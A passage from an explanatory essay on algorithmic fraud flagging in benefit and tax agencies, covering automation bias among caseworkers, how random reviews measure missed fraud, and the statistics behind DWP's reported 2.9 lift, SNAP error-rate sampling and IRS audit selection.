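Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried a similar approach with professionals in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of animals with AI help. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, and the extra step did not slow them down.

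However, they were less likely to agree with the AI even when it was right. They also found it less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. People who have committed to an answer seem to defend it. A caseworker who has decided to pay the woman with the cleaning job will be harder to sway with a weak reason, such as the new bank account, but may also dismiss a stronger one, such as the wages from a second employer.

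Whether people see advice before or after making their own judgement matters most when the advice is wrong. In a 2024 study by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging the case themselves. Most fraud flags point to honest people, so this is a fairly strong argument for asking caseworkers to decide first when the reason for a flag is weak.

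The radiologists had all the evidence, whereas a caseworker often has to write to the claimant for more. If the caseworker sees the reason only after requesting documents and deciding, and then needs more documents, the claimant goes through two checks. It would be better for the caseworker to record a provisional view from the file, see the reason, and then contact the claimant once about everything that remains. If considering the reason takes five minutes per flag, this would add about 417 hours across 5,000 flags.

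### Showing part of the reason

An agency could instead tell the caseworker what to verify without presenting it as suspicious. The screen might show "confirm the current rent with the landlord" and leave out that the system flagged the claim because of the rent. The caseworker would then know where to start and could tell the claimant what the check is about.

The agency could keep the flag hidden by attaching the same questions to random claims. This works for questions about rent, because every tenant has a rent to confirm. It doesn't work for questions about a specific outside record, such as wages from a second employer, because a randomly chosen claimant may have no second employer. Inventing one would waste the caseworker's time and alarm the claimant.

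Another option is to show the reasons only to a second reviewer. The first caseworker decides from the file, and the second reviewer then compares that decision with the reason for the flag. The second reviewer can notice that the flag was based on someone else's wages, or that the first caseworker refused the claim with no evidence beyond untidy paperwork.

This takes less work if the second reviewer sees only refusals. In the earlier example, caseworkers refused all 300 fraudulent claims and 470 honest ones, so there would be 770 second reviews instead of 5,000. But the second reviewer would never see the claim from the woman with undeclared wages, because the first caseworker saw nothing wrong and paid her. The second reviewer would also need to see approved claims whenever the flag came from evidence outside the file.

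No published trial seems to have tested either arrangement in a benefits office, but their main risks are easy to predict. Caseworkers may treat a neutral question as an accusation, and a second reviewer who knows both the flag and the first decision may simply agree with whichever seems safer.

### Matching the design to the flag

To decide whether a caseworker needs to see the reason for a flag, it helps to ask whether the reason, if true, would change what the claimant is owed. The caseworker has to know about undeclared wages because they would change that amount. Mentioning a new bank account, which wouldn't affect it, mainly adds suspicion.

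| What produced the flag | What to show the caseworker | When |
|---|---|---|
| An outside record that contradicts the claim, such as wages from a second employer | The record, its source and date, and how such records go wrong | At the start |
| A fixed rule about facts in the claim, such as several changes of rent | A neutral question, which also appears on random claims | At the start |
| A specific inconsistency between the claimant's documents | The passages that disagree | After a first reading of the file |
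| A statistical score built from many weak signs | Neither the score nor the signs; a second reviewer can see them | After the first decision |

The evidence is strongest for the first and last rows, which most closely resemble the maze and the beer reviews. The recommendation for inconsistencies is less certain. Inconsistencies are quick to check, which favours showing them immediately, but a caseworker who starts with one may not read the rest of the file properly.

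Caseworkers who are shown an outside record also need to see its known weaknesses. If HMRC's staff had seen "No return flight found; these records do not cover people who come back by land from Ireland", they would have known what to ask next.

Many flags combine these types. A model may give a claim a high score partly because of undeclared wages and partly because of a new account and a short tenancy. The agency can show the caseworker the wages as a fact to verify and withhold the score and the weaker signs. If the wages turn out to belong to someone else, the caseworker should assess the claim like any other, without a score of 87 suggesting that something must still be wrong.

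Somebody at the agency has to examine the reasons across all the flags, whether or not caseworkers see them. The Dutch model's list of indicators showed that it used citizenship, and the pattern of who was selected showed the effect. The people who could see both were the ones running the model, and van Huffelen acknowledged that they had not properly examined its results as a whole until late 2019.

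## What do random reviews reveal that flagged claims cannot?

Random reviews show an agency how much fraud its system misses. Without them, the agency can't tell whether its flags are better than picking claims at random, or whether a new kind of fraud is spreading among the claims nobody checks. DWP randomly reviews some Universal Credit claims, covering both advances and ongoing payments, but its published results take some work to interpret.

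### One hit rate, three possible systems

In the earlier example, an agency flags 5,000 of its 100,000 claims and finds that 300 are fraudulent, a hit rate of 6%. If caseworkers review nothing else, the agency has no idea how many of the other 95,000 claims are fraudulent. Here are three possibilities:

| Frauds among unflagged claims | Base rate | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 75% | 15 |
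| 1,700 | 2% | 15% | 3 |
| 5,700 | 6% | 5% | 1 |

A system that finds 300 frauds performs very well if it misses only 100, but no better than random selection if it misses 5,700. The agency would see the same 300 frauds in either case, and reviewing the flagged claims more carefully would not reveal how many were missed. This is known as the selective labels problem.

Selective labels also make trends hard to interpret. If the hit rate falls from 6% to 4%, there may be less fraud, or fraudsters may have learned to avoid being flagged.

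### Estimating what the system missed

Suppose the agency also picks 1,000 of the 95,000 unflagged claims at random and reviews them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If 1,700 of the unflagged claims are fraudulent, it should find about 18 frauds (1,000 × 1,700 ÷ 95,000). It can then estimate everything in the table:

- Missed fraud = unflagged claims × share of the random sample found fraudulent
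- Base rate = (fraud among flagged claims + missed fraud) ÷ all claims
- Recall = fraud among flagged claims ÷ (fraud among flagged claims + missed fraud)
- Lift = hit rate among flagged claims ÷ base rate

The estimates are rough, because another sample of 1,000 claims might contain 12 frauds or 25. The standard error of a sampled share *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of claims reviewed. Here *p* is about 1.8% and the standard error is 0.42 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p* gives a 95% interval of about 0.97% to 2.61%, or 920 to 2,480 missed frauds.

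Recall is therefore between 11% and 25%, and lift between 2.2 and 4.9. The simple formula is slightly inaccurate with so few frauds in the sample; an exact method gives about 1,000 to 2,700 missed frauds. The agency still can't say precisely how good its system is, but it can tell that the system is neither superb nor useless.

### Why the sample needs weights

The agency has now reviewed 6,000 claims and found that 318 (5.3%) were fraudulent. That rate is more than twice the true base rate because the agency reviewed every flagged claim but only about 1 in 95 of the others.

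To correct this, the agency weights each reviewed claim by the number of claims it represents. A flagged claim counts once and an unflagged one 95 times. The estimated number of frauds is then 300 + (18 × 95) = 2,010, or 2.0% of all claims.

The agency can avoid weights by reviewing the same percentage of both groups, but then it has to review many unflagged claims. The next table shows the results the agency would expect from three ways of drawing and analysing the sample.

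| Sample | Frauds found | Apparent base rate | Apparent lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged, no weights | 60 + 18 | 3.9% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged, weighted | 60 + 18 | 2.0% | 3.0 |
| 10% of each (500 flagged, 9,500 unflagged) | 30 + 170 | 2.0% | 3.0 |

Someone who forgot the weights would conclude that the system was half as good as it is.

### How did DWP get 2.9?

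In its July 2025 fairness assessment, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reported that its advances model was 2.9 times more effective than a random sample at identifying fraudulent requests. According to the assessment's statistical annex, DWP sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model scored as low risk, to guard against confirmation bias and to monitor what the model misses. It combines these "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests. DWP then compares the share of all high-risk requests that caseworkers refused with the share they refused in the combined sample.

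The figure of 2.9 could not come from an unweighted sample with equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests, such as 500 of each, though that is the natural reading of "equal proportions". The best possible result for the model is that caseworkers refuse no low-risk requests. If they also refuse 10% of high-risk requests, they refuse 5% of the combined sample, because half of it is high risk. The model would then be only twice as effective as the sample.

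If caseworkers refuse a share *H* of high-risk requests and a share *L* of low-risk ones, the ratio is *H* ÷ ((*H* + *L*) ÷ 2), or 2*H* ÷ (*H* + *L*). This can't exceed 2, except through chance differences between the sampled high-risk requests and the rest, and such differences would be very unlikely to raise it to 2.9.

DWP must therefore have done something else. It may have weighted the results, or "equal proportions" may mean equal rates, such as 1% of the high-risk requests and 1% of the low-risk ones. Either would make 2.9 a proper estimate of lift. DWP might instead have compared high-risk requests with low-risk ones alone, which would overstate the lift slightly. All of this is an inference from the arithmetic, since the annex describes neither weights nor such a comparison.

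Even if 2.9 is the lift, calculating the model's recall also requires the share of requests it flags. At that lift, a model that flags 1% of requests would catch 2.9% of the fraud, and one that flags 10% would catch 29%. In its public record of the model, DWP withholds how often and on what scale it uses the model, citing a freedom of information exemption.

The figure gives a rough idea of how many flagged people are honest. DWP puts fraud and error in advances at no more than £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or 7.5% of the money. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, a lift of 2.9 would mean about 22% of high-risk requests were fraudulent. So even at the top of DWP's range, nearly four in five of the people whose advances DWP held up would be honest. This treats a share of money as a share of requests, so the true figure could be somewhat different.

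### Refusals are not the same as frauds

Because DWP counts refusals as frauds, caseworkers' mistakes can distort the lift, some more than others.

If caseworkers miss a fifth of the frauds in both groups, the lift stays the same, because both rates fall by a fifth. But wrongful refusals can distort the lift. If the caseworkers in the example found every fraud but also refused 5% of honest claims, they would refuse 10.7% of flagged claims and 6.9% of claims overall. The apparent lift would be about 1.6 instead of the true 3.

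The measured lift can also be too high. Suppose caseworkers can tell which claims the system flagged and look harder at those, finding 90% of the frauds among flagged claims but only 60% of the frauds among the others. The apparent lift would then be 4.2. Hiding the source of each referral therefore makes the measurement fairer, whether or not it improves the caseworker's judgement.

### "No formal random enquiry programme"

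In his December letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, DWP permanent secretary Schofield (2025) explained that, without a formal random enquiry programme, the department infers the proportion of fraudulent advance requests from its wider fraud statistics.

This seems odd at first. If DWP reviews a random sample of low-risk requests and weights the results properly, it already has an estimate of that proportion, which it would need to calculate the lift.

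The two statements can probably both be true. The sample may be too small for DWP to publish a rate with confidence. The caseworkers who review it may also do only the usual checks on an advance, which are far less thorough than a formal enquiry into whether the claim is genuine. But both explanations also make the reported lift of 2.9 less reliable. Suppose the sample had 1,000 requests drawn at equal rates and caseworkers refused 20 of them. The 95% interval for the refusal rate would be about 1.1% to 2.9%. If they refused 5.8% of high-risk requests, the lift could be anywhere from 2 to 5. The assessment gives neither the sample size nor a margin of error for the lift.

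DWP's wider statistics are a poor substitute. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* (2025) explains that advances are not part of the benefit payment, so the staff who check the annual random sample don't review them. This may be why the 2024-25 estimate for advances ranges from zero to £60 million. When an MP on the Public Accounts Committee objected that it could not be zero, Neil Couling, the director general in charge of fraud, replied that it could be as low as, say, £5 million.

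A range this wide makes it hard to know whether the model matters. The National Audit Office reports that the model saved an estimated £4.4 million over three years, or about £1.5 million a year. Leaving aside what other controls catch, the model stops about 23% of advances fraud by value if DWP still loses £5 million a year to it, but about 2% if DWP still loses £60 million.

Schofield argued that DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud than the roughly 7,000 requests that caseworkers refused after the model flagged them. That may well be right, since the National Audit Office's 2020 report estimated advances fraud at £100 million to £150 million over 18 months. The more recent trend is less clear, because DWP's estimate for 2021-22, £20 million to £85 million, overlaps heavily with the latest range.

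DWP sent the Public Accounts Committee a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness on 10 July 2026, and the committee published it in September. The figures here, including the 2.9, are for 2024-25 or earlier.

### Targeted Case Review: 20% against 24%

Each year, DWP's Performance Measurement team reviews a random sample of ongoing Universal Credit claims. It checks what DWP's systems hold about them and asks the claimants for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details. For the 2024-25 statistics, it sampled about 12,900 claims across several benefits, or 0.05% of the total. It found that 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims were overpaid and 2 in 100 were underpaid.

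The hit rate of Targeted Case Review, which selects most of its cases with rules instead, has fallen as the programme has grown, according to the National Audit Office:

| Year | Reviews completed | Expected hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 (from August) | 25,000 | 34% | 32% |
| 2023-24 | 202,000 | 25% | 24% |
| 2024-25 | 924,000 | 24% | 20% |

In the random sample, the share of Universal Credit claims that were overpaid went down only from 23 to 21 in 100 between the two most recent years in the table, so less error among claimants can't explain all of the latest fall in the programme's hit rate. The programme also completed more than four times as many reviews. A programme that starts with the most suspicious claims has to move on to less suspicious ones as it expands, so its hit rate will usually fall even if its rules are as good as before.

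This doesn't explain why the hit rate was below the 24% in the random sample. DWP says it was lower because the random sample counts much smaller errors, including any of more than 10p a week.

Suppose that 24 out of 100 randomly chosen claims are wrong by more than 10p a week, but only 10 are wrong by enough for a Targeted Case Review to count them. If targeted reviews find 20 claims with these larger errors in every 100, they are twice as good as chance at finding them. Comparing 20 with 24 would wrongly suggest that they are worse.

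In an October 2024 equality analysis, DWP justified the programme partly on the ground that targeting raises the share of claims found to have errors by around 12 percentage points. The National Audit Office's account doesn't say what DWP compared. If DWP used the 2023-24 hit rate of 24%, reviews without targeting would have found errors in about 12% of claims, giving a lift (the ratio of the two rates) of 2. With the 2024-25 hit rate of 20%, the same gap would imply a rate of 8% without targeting and a lift of 2.5.

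For this to fit with the random sample, Targeted Case Review would have to disregard at least half of the errors counted in the annual sample. The threshold might explain that if most errors are small. Some of the gap may also be errors that Targeted Case Review misses because it checks claims less thoroughly than the team that reviews the annual sample.

DWP should be able to settle this without any new reviews. Its staff calculate the monetary error in each incorrect claim in the annual sample, so DWP could count only the errors large enough to matter to Targeted Case Review. DWP also puts some randomly chosen claims through Targeted Case Review. Comparing these with the targeted claims would be better still, because the same agents would have reviewed both to the same standard.

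Comparing selected cases with random ones is about to matter more. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that DWP is testing a machine-learning model to choose cases for the programme, and will consider alternatives if it doesn't perform as expected. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab object that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so most people go through an intrusive check for nothing. They are right about the burden, but whether 21% is a poor result for the selection method depends on how often random reviews would find an error under the same rules. If the random rate is 10%, the current method spares many honest people a review, but if it is 20%, there is hardly any point in using a selection method.

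### Even a random sample rests on assumptions

Random reviews measure only the errors that reviewers can detect. Someone paid in cash for unrecorded work may pass even the most thorough check, so the true fraud rate could be higher than the measured one.

The true fraud rate could also be lower than the measured rate, because some people never respond to the review. In its annual statistics, DWP counts some overpayments as fraud because the claimant did not engage or provide evidence. These made up 2.2% of Universal Credit spending in 2023-24 and 0.9% in 2024-25. Total measured fraud fell from 10.8% of spending to 8.0% over the same period, so this category accounted for nearly half of the fall. Perhaps fewer fraudsters abandoned their claims when DWP contacted them, or DWP got better at reaching honest people who would previously have missed the letter.

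### Finding fraud that nobody was looking for

A rule finds only the kind of fraud its author had in mind, and a model flags claims that resemble past cases. Random reviews can reveal new kinds of fraud because they don't depend on anyone's idea of what fraud looks like. DWP includes some in Targeted Case Review for this reason.

Suppose fraudsters start using a website that produces convincing tenancy agreements, and 400 of the 95,000 unflagged claims contain one. The chance that a random review of 1,000 claims includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 400 ÷ 95,000)^1,000, or about 99%. If only 40 claims contain a forged agreement, the chance is about 34%. Random reviews are therefore likely to catch a new fraud only once it is fairly common. A tip-off or an alert caseworker may well catch it sooner.

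The caseworker also has to recognise the forgery. A caseworker who sees only one agreement with odd formatting may think nothing of it, and a quick check of the application form wouldn't reveal the forgery at all. It helps if somebody compares the random cases and records whether each claim was wrong and, if so, why.

DWP's annual sample shows the value of recording causes. Overpayments of Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of long-term disability or illness, rose from 0.4% of spending in 2023-24 to 1.3% in 2024-25, mainly because more claimants had not reported that their condition had improved. These cases would be hard to find through data matching, because employers and airlines have no record that somebody can now dress without help.

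Knowing the causes also helps an agency decide where to aim its flags. In the 2024-25 sample, the three largest sources of Universal Credit fraud were undeclared earnings, undeclared partners and undeclared savings or other assets. DWP has been developing a separate machine-learning model for each of these, with the earnings model aimed at self-employed people. In the next year's sample, overpayments fell from 9.7% to 8.5% of Universal Credit spending. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) attributes most of this fall to a reduction in fraud relating to earnings, such as self-employed people under-declaring their income.

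### When a model learns from its own choices

DWP trains its advances model on the outcomes of earlier requests, and retrains it if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities between groups. If the earlier model determined which requests caseworkers reviewed, it also determined which review outcomes are available to train the next model.

The agency that flags every claim with a new bank account reviews only those claims and finds fraud in 6% of them. When it retrains its model, it can treat the 95,000 unreviewed claims as honest, but then the model learns that people with older accounts never commit fraud. If it leaves those claims out instead, every training example has a new account, and the model learns nothing about people with older ones. Either way, the agency has no reason to start checking claims with older accounts, and the 1,700 frauds among them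 go undetected.

The loop gets worse when fraudsters adapt. Suppose they begin using accounts they opened years ago. The hit rate among new accounts falls, so the agency retrains the model. The new data show that new accounts are less risky than before, but contain no information about the fraud that has moved to older accounts.

Random reviews of unflagged claims break the loop by finding fraud the model missed. The 18 frauds in the sample of 1,000 all involve older accounts, and if 10 of them also involve a forged payslip, the agency has something new to look for. It should weight these cases correctly in training, or the model will overestimate how common fraud is. Eighteen examples are too few to train a model on, but further reviews will add more over the years. Even with random selection, if caseworkers refuse honest people with untidy paperwork, the model will learn to flag untidy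 paperwork.

Developers can correct some of a model's mistakes without random reviews. DWP's fairness assessment found that the advances model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but that caseworkers were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group once referred. The model evidently overestimated the risk for older people. Caseworkers' refusals and approvals show this error, so retraining the model on those decisions should help.

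The opposite mistake leaves no such evidence. If the model underestimates the risk in some group's requests, it rarely refers them, and nobody finds out what it missed. This matters for interpreting DWP's results on nationality. The model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and caseworkers refused about the same share of referrals in both groups. DWP regards this as inconsistent and plans to retrain the model, and the National Audit Office describes non-UK nationals as over-referred.

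They may be right, but equal refusal rates don't show it. The same pattern would appear if the model treated everyone alike and fraudulent requests were more common among people recorded as non-UK nationals, some of whom may be fraudsters using a false identity. It would also appear if the model missed a lot of fraud by UK nationals.

The random sample of low-risk requests could help distinguish between these explanations. If caseworkers refused 3% of the low-risk requests from UK nationals and 0.5% of those from other people, the model would be flagging too few requests from UK nationals, and retraining it on high-risk referrals alone would not correct that. The assessment doesn't break the low-risk results down by nationality. DWP also withholds the description of its training data, so outsiders can't check whether it trains the model on the low-risk sample.

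## How many claims should be reviewed at random, and is it fair to the people chosen?

How many claims to review at random depends on what the agency wants to find out. In the example of 100,000 claims, a few hundred random reviews are enough to show that the flags identify fraud better than chance, but comparing two groups of claimants can take thousands. About 98% of the people reviewed will be honest, so each extra review needs a good reason.

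### What different questions cost

In the example, 1,000 random reviews of unflagged claims give an estimate of between 920 and 2,480 missed frauds. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews, so halving it takes four times as many reviews. With 4,000 reviews, the range is about 1,310 to 2,090.

Of those 4,000 people, about 72 will have committed fraud and 3,928 will be honest. Reviewing all 4,000 would take one person about 17 years at one review a day, the pace of DWP's Targeted Case Review. That is on top of the 21 years for the flagged claims.

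| What the agency wants to know | Random reviews of unflagged claims |
|---|---|
| Do the flags beat chance? | About 300 |
| How many frauds does the system miss, give or take 780? | 1,000 |
| How many does it miss, give or take 390? | 4,000 |
| Has the share of missed fraud risen from 1.8% to 2.4% in a year? | About 9,000 in each year |
| Is fraud twice as common in a group that makes up a tenth of claimants (3.6% against 1.8%)? | About 8,900 |

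(The last two rows give the agency a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it exists.)

Even a fairly large sample can leave substantial changes uncertain, as DWP's annual statistics show. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports that the latest fall in Universal Credit overpayments, from a revised 9.5% of spending to 8.5%, was not statistically significant, although one percentage point is worth about £800 million a year. The fall in overpayments from undeclared earnings, from 2.5% to 1.8%, was significant. DWP therefore has stronger evidence that overpayments from undeclared earnings fell than that total overpayments did.

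DWP reviewed 3,998 Universal Credit claims for these figures, or 0.07% of the total (DWP, *Background Information and Methodology Note*, 2026). Such a small share is enough because precision depends mainly on the number of reviews and very little on the size of the programme. This favours large agencies, which can review a smaller share of their claims. A Universal Credit claimant has roughly a 1 in 1,400 chance of being selected in a given year, but a council with only 10,000 claims would have to review about 2,900 of them to match the precision of the 4,000 reviews in the example.

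### Why small groups need so many more

Suppose the agency wants to know whether its system overlooks fraud among people of one nationality, who make up a tenth of claimants. A random sample of 4,000 will include about 400 of them, and about 7 of those will have committed fraud if the group's fraud rate is average. The 95% interval for the group's rate would then run from 0.7% to 3.6%, so the agency couldn't tell whether fraud in the group was half as common as average or twice as common.

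The agency could instead draw equal numbers from each group, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does in its tests of how to audit an algorithm for bias. It would then need about 2,500 reviews rather than 8,900. But the paper sampled data points, while the agency would be putting people through reviews. 13% of the smaller group would face one, compared with 1.5% of everyone else, so an agency checking whether it treats a nationality unfairly would be investigating people of that nationality about nine times as often.

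Waiting would usually be better. At 4,000 reviews a year, with everybody equally likely to be chosen, the agency would reach 8,900 in a little over two years. It could then pool the results, provided fraud hadn't changed much in the meantime.

Checking whether the system catches the same share of each group's fraud is harder still, because the agency needs fraudulent claims to compare and most reviews don't find one. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) avoids this problem in one of its tests by sampling only cases already known to be positive, so every case is informative. A benefits agency doesn't know in advance which claims are fraudulent, so it would need about 5,600 random reviews to find 100 missed frauds.

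### SNAP: a small sample with a large bill attached

Federal rules set a minimum number of random reviews for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. *§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires a state with at least 60,000 households on its caseload to review at least 2,400 of them a year, or 1,020 if the state agrees not to dispute the resulting error rate on the basis of sample size. States with the smallest caseloads must review at least 300. Federal staff then recheck some of the cases, including at least 400 in each of the largest states that chose the smaller sample.

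States also draw a separate sample of households whose benefits they refused, suspended or ended, normally 800 a year in larger states. Fraud flags would never lead an agency to these cases, because it isn't paying these households.

These samples were adequate for monitoring, but Congress has now tied much more money to the results. USDA, which runs SNAP, says states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their residents' benefits, starting as early as October 2027 in most cases. Grocery Dive reports that the national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62% and that all but 10 states were above 6%.

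Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, show that the sample is too imprecise to determine reliably what a state should pay. A typical state's 95% interval spans about 4.4 percentage points, while the middle payment bands are 2 points wide. Using the 2023 figures, they calculate that chance in sampling alone could have determined whether California paid nothing or more than $2 billion.

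Reviewing more cases would make the estimates more precise, but it would also cost more. States reviewed 45,467 cases in 2023, and Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the reviews cost about $100 million a year. Narrowing the typical interval to 2 points would take nearly five times as many reviews, which might bring the annual cost close to $500 million. Even then, a state close to a boundary could fall on either side of it by chance.

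A benefits agency could save money by reviewing a smaller random sample and accepting a less precise estimate. Under SNAP's older penalties, which still apply, the government can sanction a state only if the bottom of the confidence interval for its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate two years in a row. Similarly, the agency could scrap or expand its fraud model only when the whole interval for the model's lift supports that decision.

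### Recovering money or learning something

A random review usually finds less fraud than a targeted one. In the example, 1,000 reviews of flagged claims find 60 frauds, and 1,000 random reviews of unflagged claims find 18. The agency gives up less than this difference by choosing at random, because it already reviews every flagged claim and could only use 1,000 spare reviews on claims just below the threshold. If 3% of those were fraudulent, it would find 30 frauds, 12 more than with random reviews.

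The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has faced this choice for decades. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of tax returns, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to train the models that choose ordinary audits. The sample used to include about 15,000 returns a year, but it shrank to 4,000 for tax year 2017 and 1,500 for 2020, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

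For 2021 the IRS again chose 4,000 returns, using a new method based on machine learning. Every return had some chance of being among the first 1,500, which the IRS uses to estimate errors across the population. It picked the other 2,500 because the taxpayers seemed likely to owe a lot more tax. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate less certain.

The pressure to favour recovery has probably grown since then. CFO Brew reports that the IRS lost about 36% of its examinations and collections staff between fiscal 2024 and January 2026, and that its audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion in a year.

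### Can one set of audits do both jobs?

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS on a way of choosing audits that recovers money and still measures the whole population. It works like this:

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in.
2. The agency can take a few of the highest-ranked returns outright.
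3. It turns the other predictions into weights. A setting called α controls how steeply the weights rise with the predicted tax. When α is close to zero, every return has nearly the same chance of selection, and when it is high, the audits concentrate on the riskiest returns.
4. The agency sorts the returns into groups with similar weights. It picks a group at random, favouring those with higher weights, and then picks a return from that group purely by chance. It repeats this until it has used up its budget.
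5. After the audits, it divides the tax found on each return by that return's chance of selection, and adds up the results to estimate the total for the population.
6. It retrains the model on the new audits and starts again the next year.

The division in step 5 corrects for the uneven selection, just as the weights did for flagged and unflagged claims. Over many repetitions, the estimates average to the true figure. Any single estimate can be far off, because a find on a return with a 1 in 500 chance of selection is multiplied by 500. The agency can limit this error by guaranteeing each group a minimum chance of selection.

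Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they knew every outcome. In each simulated year, the program selected 600 returns from more than 10,000.

| How the audits were chosen | Tax found over the period | Average bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
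| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, plus a small random share | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The new method, with a setting that favours precision | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The new method found more than three times as much tax as random audits did, and only about 7% less than auditing the taxpayers with the highest predictions. It also audited fewer compliant taxpayers than random selection did.

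Its estimates varied much more, however. When bias and spread are combined, they typically missed the truth by about 25%, compared with about 10% for the simpler mix in the third row. Henderson and colleagues still reject the simpler mix's estimates for most public purposes, because nothing guarantees that the bias will be small. This is fair, since they could measure the bias only because they knew the right answer. An agency wouldn't know it, but could calculate the spread of an unbiased estimate and reduce it by averaging several years.

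More recent work also supports keeping some randomness in the selection. Insurers typically investigate the most suspicious claims, but *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes giving each claim a chance of investigation proportional to its predicted risk. In simulations, selecting claims this way produced an accurate picture of fraud over time. Testing the strategy on real claims would be harder because it requires a set of randomly investigated claims, which insurers seldom have.

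*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes an algorithm that mostly audits cases whose score falls below a moving threshold, but also gives every case a small chance of a random audit. In the worst case, the number of audits grows with the number of cases to the power of two-thirds. Ignoring constants, that is about 2,200 audits for 100,000 cases and 10,000 for a million. This suggests that a growing agency would need more random reviews, but for a smaller share of its claimants.

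### Random selection among people already flagged

Some agencies that say they select people at random choose only from a group they already suspect. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank (SVB), which pays state pensions and child benefit, builds risk profiles from rules about things like how many people are registered at an address. *Prevention & enforcement*, SVB's entry in the government's algorithm register, explains that staff investigate a random sample of the people who fit a profile. SVB can also leave out people it has investigated recently, so that it doesn't keep investigating the same people.

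Reviewing flagged claims at random has advantages. If the agency in the example reviewed 500 of its 5,000 flagged claims this way, it would learn that the hit rate was between about 4% and 8%, and it would leave the other 4,500 people alone. Random selection would also prevent officials from choosing whom to investigate by surname.

But it would still learn nothing about the other 95,000 claims. Choosing at random within the flagged group also doesn't make the profile itself any fairer, because only people who fit the profile bear the burden. UWV's random selection is different if it draws from all applications, as it seems to, because people with no risk factors can also be chosen.

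### The objection from people under no suspicion

A person chosen at random has given the agency no reason to doubt them, and the review may be more intrusive than the one a suspect gets. For its annual statistics, DWP interviews claimants in detail, and for means-tested benefits it asks for statements from all their bank accounts. If people don't cooperate, DWP suspends and then ends their claims, and it counts them as frauds.

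Some of these people were evidently entitled to their money. DWP used to keep counting them as frauds even if they claimed Universal Credit again. It now asks returning claimants for the missing evidence and stops counting them as frauds if they supply it. This change cut its fraud estimate for 2024-25 by £130 million, or about 0.2% of Universal Credit spending. That is equivalent to perhaps 8 claims in a sample of 4,000, but those claimants lost money they needed for rent because of a review done for statistics.

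Checks that find nothing wrong may also make people less compliant afterwards. Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can happen to taxpayers after an audit.

Random selection can be defended as fair because it gives almost everyone the same chance of review, whatever their nationality or the age of their bank account, and in a large programme that chance is tiny. This is a good answer to a charge of discrimination, but it is less convincing to the person chosen, because a review is harder for some people than for others. Someone with one employer and a printer may finish in an hour, while someone with three casual jobs and poor English may lose days of work and is more likely to miss the deadline. Some people are also left out of the selection. DWP excludes people who are terminally ill, for example, which is humane, and SNAP excludes households already under investigation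 for fraud.

Agencies can also make random reviews less burdensome by having a caseworker check the file against other records without contacting the claimant. But this check misses whatever the file leaves out. Until 2021-22, DWP reviewed State Pension claims using only the information it already held. When it began contacting pensioners, it found new types of error.

The agency could check all 4,000 files but contact only a random quarter of the people. Those 1,000 full reviews would show how much the file checks miss, and the other 3,000 people would never hear from the agency. The estimate would be less precise than one based on 4,000 full reviews, but perhaps not by much if the file checks catch most of the errors.

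Payments should also continue during a random review, since there is no suspicion to justify stopping them. It is harder to decide what to do about people who never answer. If 1,000 people receive a letter, 18 turn out to be committing fraud and 50 don't reply, the fraud rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 6.8%. That range is far wider than the sampling error, and it is the main argument for DWP's harsh rule. A reminder, a phone call and a home visit would get some of these people to reply. For the rest, the agency could publish the range instead of presuming that people who don't reply are committing fraud.

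A review can even leave the person better off. In the latest sample of Disability Living Allowance claims, DWP was underpaying 7 in 100 claimants and overpaying 2 in 100. Fraud flags are designed to find only overpayments, so a random review may be the first time anyone checks whether a claimant is getting too little. Universal Credit claimants are less likely to gain from a review, because overpayments of that benefit are far more common than underpayments.

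Perhaps the best reply is that checks burden some honest people even without random reviews. In the example, the burden falls on 4,700 honest people with new bank accounts, although 85% of the fraud is among people with older ones. The 4,700 can reasonably ask everyone else to share the trouble of finding out where the fraud is.

This argument holds only if the agency uses what it learns and the sample is large enough to draw conclusions about the people it is meant to protect. The IRS's random audits used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the income of low-paid workers. Since the redesign, they have included fewer than 500. The change spares about 2,000 low-income households a line-by-line audit each year, but it more than doubles the margin of error in estimates of how often such households claim the credit incorrectly.

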